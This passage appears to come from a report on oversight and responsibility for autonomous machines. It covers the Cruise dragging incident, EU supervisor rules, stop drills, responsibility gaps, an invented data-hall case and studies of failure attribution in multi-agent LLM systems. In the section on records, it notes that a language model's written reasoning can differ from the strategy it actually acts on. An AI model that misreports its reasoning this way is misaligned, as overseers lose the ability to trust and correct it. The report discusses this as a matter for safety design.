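3. The software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision. Instead of staying where it was, the car set off again to pull over to the curb.
4. It dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour.

The car had also calculated its location incorrectly and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the curb, so pulling over would have achieved little even after a real side collision.

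On 7 November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall, as quoted by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the collision detection system could make a car try to pull over when it should have stayed still, and this could happen after the car hit a pedestrian low on the ground in its path.

Cruise commissioned both investigations, which is a reason for some caution. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), who draws on both reports, notes that Exponent's analysis is public only in redacted form. However, Smith's concern mostly affects the account of what the companies said and knew, and Cruise's recall describes the same technical fault.

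Pulling over after a minor side collision makes sense because it gets the car out of traffic. But here the car misclassified the impact, its response depended on that classification, and no independent control prevented the second movement. One possible control would keep a car still after any impact until a person, or a sensor not used to classify the collision, confirmed that nobody was underneath. Cars would then block traffic after some harmless scrapes, and remote staff would have more requests to answer, but these drawbacks seem acceptable when the alternative could be dragging someone.

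Repair robots could make a similar mistake by returning to the charging station as a safety response to unexpected resistance. The arm might have hooked a cable or a technician's sleeve, so the robot should stop and wait until someone has looked.

### What EU law requires of a remote supervisor

The Machinery Regulation will govern many repair robots in Europe. It covers robots that move between fixed places of work, such as racks, but not robotaxis, because it excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle law. Point 3.1.1 of its Annex III defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. The supervisor is the person responsible for watching over the machinery, and the supervisory function is the device through which the supervisor remotely receives information and alerts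 and gives limited orders.

Point 3.2.4 sets out what this function must do, where it is relevant:

- It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether its position is safe.
- It must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- The only remote orders it may allow are to stop the machine, to start it, or to move it to a safe position and a safe state.
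- It may allow these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
- If the function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

This gives the supervisor fewer powers than the hall needs. The list of remote orders doesn't include refusing a diagnosis or choosing cleaning over replacement, so approvals would probably have to go through a separate system, such as the scheduler.

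Read literally, the rule that the supervisor must be able to see the machine applies to stopping as well as starting, so a broken camera could disable the remote stop when the supervisor most wants it. Making the robot stop automatically whenever the view is lost would avoid this problem. Official guidance might clarify the rule, since IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, reports that one of the groups drafting the guidance covers autonomous mobile machines.

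Under point 3.3, the robot's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor orders an action remotely. This is necessary because a remote stop command can arrive too late. If an arm moves at one metre per second and the supervisor's reaction time and the network delay total 1.5 seconds, the arm travels 1.5 metres before the command reaches it. A supervisor who is looking at another robot won't react at all. The robot must therefore work inside a protected enclosure or detect nearby people and obstacles, and some robots will need both, depending on the risk assessment.

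The European Union regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Some older notices give 14 January because the EU later corrected the date, as a table from IBF Solutions shows. The 2026 AI amendments left the date unchanged, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a Northern Ireland government paper. Sellers may keep supplying robots that entered the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027, so a buyer that year should ask which rules a robot meets.

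The further requirements for AI in machinery don't have to apply until August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection until then, because the regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on matters such as data governance and quality management. That is a fair criticism of how the law treats AI development, but the regulation already limits what the finished machine may do. An autonomous machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and an outside body must always test safety components that learn.

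### Practising the stop

A stop control that nobody has used for a year may not work. Under the European Union rules, users must be able to test safety functions where applicable, and the machine must come with the equipment needed for the tests.

If 300 stop drills produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At one drill a day, 300 drills take about ten months. A single failure raises the total needed to about 470. Engineers also have to find and fix the cause, and the earlier drills are then weaker evidence of the failure rate after the fix.

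The result applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred stops of idle robots on quiet mornings are weak evidence that a stop will work on a robot that is holding a switch while the network fails. If the operator divides the drills equally among the four kinds of stop, each kind gets 75, and 75 successes show only that its failure rate is under about 4%. Fleet-wide stops are so disruptive that an operator might manage only ten full rehearsals, and even if all ten succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

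Some drills should begin with a planted fault instead of someone pressing the button, because people may take longer to notice a problem than the robots take to stop. If noticing takes 45 minutes on average instead of the assumed 30, the estimated number of wrong reseats rises from 22 to 33 for the fleet at 60 reseats an hour.

A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for a stop that protects network links, but it is far too high for one that protects a technician. Two stop devices that each fail 1% of the time would fail together once in 10,000 attempts if their failures are unrelated. A shared cable or power supply could make both fail at once, so some drills should disable one device and test whether the other still stops the robot.

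## Assigning responsibility and keeping the records that support it

If a robot removes a healthy switch in spite of the limits and the stop button, the question "who is responsible?" can mean four things:

- Who caused the removal?
- Who had the power to prevent it?
- Who must explain it to customers, regulators or anyone it hurt?
- Who must pay for it?

After the Cruise collision, the questions of who caused the harm, who could have prevented it and who had to explain it had different answers. Both the human driver and Cruise's car injured the pedestrian, and Cruise could have prevented the dragging but not the first impact. Cruise also had to explain the crash to regulators. In a November 2024 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted giving a false report to the federal road-safety regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for it.

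A machine can be responsible for an outcome only in the sense of having caused it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider treating a new AI agent like an apprentice who earns trust through good work. They add that an AI system would lack an apprentice's accountability, because nobody can punish it or make it answer for its actions. People or companies have to explain what happened and pay for any damage.

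### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could have predicted it.
2. The maker and the operator can't predict how a learning machine will behave.
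3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The argument is weak because people can predict that a system will make mistakes without predicting each one. Nobody in the invented hall can tell which healthy switch the diagnosing system will wrongly report as faulty next, but trials show that about 5% of its confirmed reports are false. A manager who lets robots act on those reports without safeguards has made a choice and can answer for it. The argument is weaker still for legal liability, because courts can make a company pay for a defective product without proof that it was careless. The gap remains only for mistakes of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for those, but a company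 can still explain them and pay for the damage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also explains that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong, sometimes even when somebody clearly deserves the blame. Good records make this easier.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people who operate automated systems are blamed too easily for accidents. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, but one that takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers rather than the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, attention went to the mistakes of operators whose automated systems had left them confused about what was happening.

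However, the nearest person may really be at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers, which fits the idea of a crumple zone. But it also found that the driver had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. Elish's idea explains who tends to get blamed, but we need other evidence to judge whether they deserve it.

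People don't always blame the person nearest to a failure. After the San Francisco blackout, critics blamed Waymo rather than its remote agents. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, a duty only the company could meet.

### What counts as human control

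In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for people to be in control of an autonomous system. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. For example, a repair robot assigned to remove a switch should stop if the reason for removing it disappears. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and appreciate their moral responsibility for its effects.

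Neither condition requires someone to approve each action. A hall where machines reseat transceivers without approval could pass, while one could fail even though a reviewer approves everything, if the reviewer doesn't read it. That seems right, and much better than counting the people in the loop.

The conditions are hard to apply, though. Tracking doesn't settle whose reasons count when the operator wants a fast repair and a technician wants the robot to keep its distance, and there is no agreed score at which a system passes. Tracing can be satisfied by an engineer who understands the system but has no power to change it. In a hall with several suppliers, there may be no one who understands the whole chain.

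### A wrong removal in the invented hall

In an invented example, the link between switches 11 and 12 keeps losing data because switch 11 is faulty, and three milder repairs haven't helped. At 14:00, a cooling problem elsewhere brings the queue for the hall's two reviewers to 360 proposals, and the operator wants it cleared within an hour. That leaves 20 seconds per proposal instead of the usual four minutes. The diagnosing system wrongly identifies switch 12 as faulty, a reviewer approves its replacement in 20 seconds, and a robot from another supplier removes a healthy switch with 96 links.

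The AI supplier built the system that made the mistake. A wrong diagnosis isn't negligent in itself, since every diagnostic system makes some. This one reported a 55% chance that switch 12 was at fault and a 45% chance that it was switch 11. The supplier had also warned the integrator, the company that connected the systems, that accuracy drops when many links fail at once. The supplier could have made the system answer "uncertain" in such a close case, but otherwise it did most of what it could.

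The robot removed exactly the switch named in its order, and its maker knew nothing about the diagnosis. But the robot has a setting that blocks the removal of a switch that still carries traffic, and the maker shipped the robot with that setting off. In the federated design by Qin and colleagues, a request from another robot can't relax the rules of the robot that carries it out. If this robot had followed a rule like that and the setting had been on by default, it would have refused the order. The maker therefore bears some responsibility for leaving the setting off by default.

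The integrator is more at fault. It knew about the weakness in surges, yet its software passed on only the more likely switch, so reviewers never saw the 45%. It also left the traffic check off because connecting the robots to the traffic software would have taken two more weeks. The integrator made both decisions itself and had months to choose differently.

The operator set the one-hour target. Its managers knew that two reviewers had 360 proposals to read, and they could have paused the robots. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload per reviewer, beyond which the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. This hall had no such maximum. The operator had also accepted the combined system after testing it with only one fault at a time.

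The reviewer was the last person who could have stopped the removal, so is the easiest to blame. The reviewer had the formal power to refuse, but the screen didn't show the other switch, and the target left no time to look for it. Refusing everything would have saved switch 12 but left many broken links unrepaired. It is fair to expect a reviewer to report that 20 seconds isn't enough, provided that nobody at the hall is punished for saying so.

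The judgement changes if the facts do.

| Changed fact | Who becomes mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| The queue was short and the screen showed the 45% chance for switch 11 | The reviewer |
| The AI supplier knew about the weakness in surges and kept quiet | The AI supplier |
| The order named switch 11, but the robot took switch 12 | The robot maker |
| The reviewer asked for a pause and a manager refused | The operator, and that manager in particular |

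In each row, responsibility moves to someone who could have known that something was wrong, had time to act and had the authority to change it. A person without the information can only guess whether to refuse, one without the time can't use the information, and one without the authority can only watch. Smith speculated that an odd version of this last problem arose in the Waymo blackout, when remote agents may have been able to reach the cars but the cars may have rejected everything they recommended.

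Responsibility for a decision should lie with someone who had the information, time and authority to change it. If the person who made the decision lacked one of these, the next step is to find out who caused that. For the 20-second approval, it was the manager who set the target and the integrator that designed the screen.

A company could try to exploit this rule by avoiding information, so "had the information" has to include what a competent company would have found out, such as how its reviewers perform in a surge. Several parties can be responsible under the rule, and it gives no way to divide the blame among them. It is also a poor guide to who should pay, because the party most at fault may be a small firm with no money.

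The rule is most useful before anything goes wrong, when the operator can check whether each person who approves actions will have all three. If a reviewer will have only 20 seconds to review a switch, the operator should treat the replacement as unreviewed and limit it accordingly.

### What the law settles

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) mainly determines who pays for damage caused by defective products. Member states must have it in national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

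If the robot had dropped switch 12 on a technician, the technician could have claimed against the maker of any product whose defect caused the injury. Where several companies are liable, the injured person can demand the full amount from any one of them. A company can't reduce what it owes because a third party, such as a hasty reviewer, also contributed to the injury. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the companies don't comply. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

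The directive does not compensate the hall for the removal itself, because only people can claim, not companies, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Contracts and national law determine who pays for the dead links.

Much remains unsettled when several suppliers' systems interact. Courts will have to decide whether the hall's connected systems are one product or several, and whether the integrator counts as a manufacturer. They must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the one in question, so the robot maker can't ignore where the robot's orders come from. But it is unclear when a wrong diagnosis amounts to a defect, since a system with 95% precision is wrong one time in 20 even when it works as advertised. National law and contracts govern how the companies divide the costs among themselves. They also govern claims that someone was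 careless, such as a claim against the operator over its one-hour target. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 names responsible bodies in advance. Every vehicle authorised under it must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the vehicle drives itself. A licensed operator must oversee journeys with nobody in charge on board. If a person in the car may have to take over, the Act calls them the user-in-charge and protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself. This protection comes close to a legal ban on one kind of moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. The user-in-charge is still responsible for other things, such as insurance.

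Most of the scheme depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government was aiming to have it fully running in the second half of 2027. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash caused by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act makes it much easier to know whom to ask, but it assigns responsibility vehicle by vehicle. If two companies' robotaxis block each other and trap an ambulance, each car has its own responsible entity, but no entity is responsible for their combined effect. Each entity also has to settle matters with its own sensor, mapping and software suppliers.

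Neither law makes anyone responsible for a repair hall as a whole, but the companies could assign that responsibility by contract. The operator or the integrator could agree to answer to outsiders for the whole chain, with a right to demand records from the other companies. Reid and colleagues describe agreements between organisations whose AI agents share an environment. These can cover each party's obligations, how it configures its agents, how the parties settle disputes and who bears liability.

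### The record of one action

Without a shared record, each company in the hall could produce a log in which its own system worked properly. The table uses invented entries to show what the record of the removal should contain.

| Part of the record | Entry for the removal of switch 12 |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Error and packet counts from switches 11 and 12, with the source and time of each reading |
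| Model version | The diagnosing system's version and settings, its full input, and its full output, including the 45% for switch 11 |
| Command | "Replace switch 12", both as the scheduler sent it and as the robot received it |
| Permission | The rule and account that allowed the order, and the name of the person who agreed to leave the traffic check off |
| Approver | Reviewer B, who opened the proposal at 14:31:00 and approved it at 14:31:20, with about 170 others waiting |
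| What the approver saw | A saved image of the screen, on which switch 11 doesn't appear as a possible cause |
| Physical result | Camera images before and after, the serial number of the removed switch, and the 96 links that went down |
| Verification | The new switch has the same fault on its link to switch 11, and a bench test finds the old switch 12 healthy |

One order number should link all of these entries across the four companies' systems, and the systems' clocks should agree. Qin and colleagues include the duty to record as a separate part of every permission, which also specifies whether the record stays with the robot, goes to the fleet or is visible to people.

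The image of the reviewer's screen matters because a later investigator will see far more than the reviewer did, including a bench test that makes the mistake look obvious. The time spent on the review and the length of the queue matter for the same reason, but if managers also use approval times to rank reviewers, people will learn to leave proposals open while they do something else.

The record should also include a language model's explanation of its diagnosis, but not as proof of how the model reached it. Reid and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it acts on. Saving the input and rerunning the same model version on it is more reliable, so the contract should require the AI supplier to keep old versions available.

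The records are small enough to keep in full. If each of the hall's 345 daily reports took five megabytes, ten years of reports would take about 6.3 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Ten years is a sensible minimum in the EU, because the right to claim under the new directive normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market. For injuries that take a long time to appear, the period is 25 years. The records should be stored where no supplier can edit them.

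Reid and colleagues also suggest a way to test the quality of records. The operator picks some completed jobs and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The operator then measures how accurate the reviewers are, how long they take, and which handovers between systems they miss.

### Can anyone tell which system caused a failure?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a complete record doesn't establish why something failed. Blaming the last visible error confuses the point where a failure was noticed with its cause. In the hall, the last visible error is a robot removing a switch, but that was the only step carried out as ordered.

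Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well AI can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure when several language-model agents work together. They defined the responsible step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 such systems. Three human experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and felt unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. The best AI method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at identifying the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, which is only slightly better than the average of about 12% expected from random guessing.

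Later work has raised the scores.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result on each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
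| Liao and colleagues, automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 220 new failures and varied what the investigator could see. Adding each agent's inputs and settings to its outputs nearly doubled the share of steps identified correctly. This is the best evidence for saving what each system received as well as what it sent. In these runs, the investigator also had the correct answer to the failed task. Without that answer, its scores with full records were 59.1% and 26.1%. In one of the three systems, early mistakes were especially hard to find. The investigator found 8% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third.

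Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the Who&When failures in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method starts where the failure became visible, traces the information backwards, and marks where errors entered, spread or were corrected. It also looks for agents stuck in a loop. A language model then judges which of up to four candidates, if corrected, would have prevented the failure, but nobody reruns the system to check. The results in the table used GPT-4o, and the three other models tested found fewer of the right steps. Even at its best, the method names the wrong agent in about a quarter of cases, which is far too often to use it for assigning blame.

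A failure may not have a single correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) had three experts mark every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made AI look worse at finding the causes of failures than it is, because they accepted only one answer. That is partly fair, but even with the paper's own scoring, which gives partial credit, the best single model scored about 0.44 out of 1 on the harder, hand-built system, against 0.13 for guessing. Combining models from different companies helped a little.

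The answer also depends on the rule for choosing a culprit. Zhang and colleagues' rule would blame the diagnosing system in the hall because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker who should have caught the mistake but didn't, which here would be the reviewer. *VerifyMAS* (2026) allows several culprits but excludes an agent that only followed a faulty instruction, so the robot probably wouldn't be blamed. Chen and colleagues' rule makes sense for finding a software component to repair, but applying it to a person who had 20 seconds and an incomplete screen would build a moral crumple zone into the investigation.

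An investigator using any of these rules would miss both the manager's one-hour target and the integrator's decision to leave the traffic check off, because neither is a step in the log. The investigator has to look for such decisions separately, so the permission entry names the person who agreed to the setting.

For now, automatic attribution is better at showing engineers where to look first than at assigning responsibility. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods, applied to many failures of one system, correctly identified the agent that caused the most. A hall could use the total failures attributed to each agent to decide which supplier's system to examine, and leave any finding against a company or a reviewer to people who have read the whole record.
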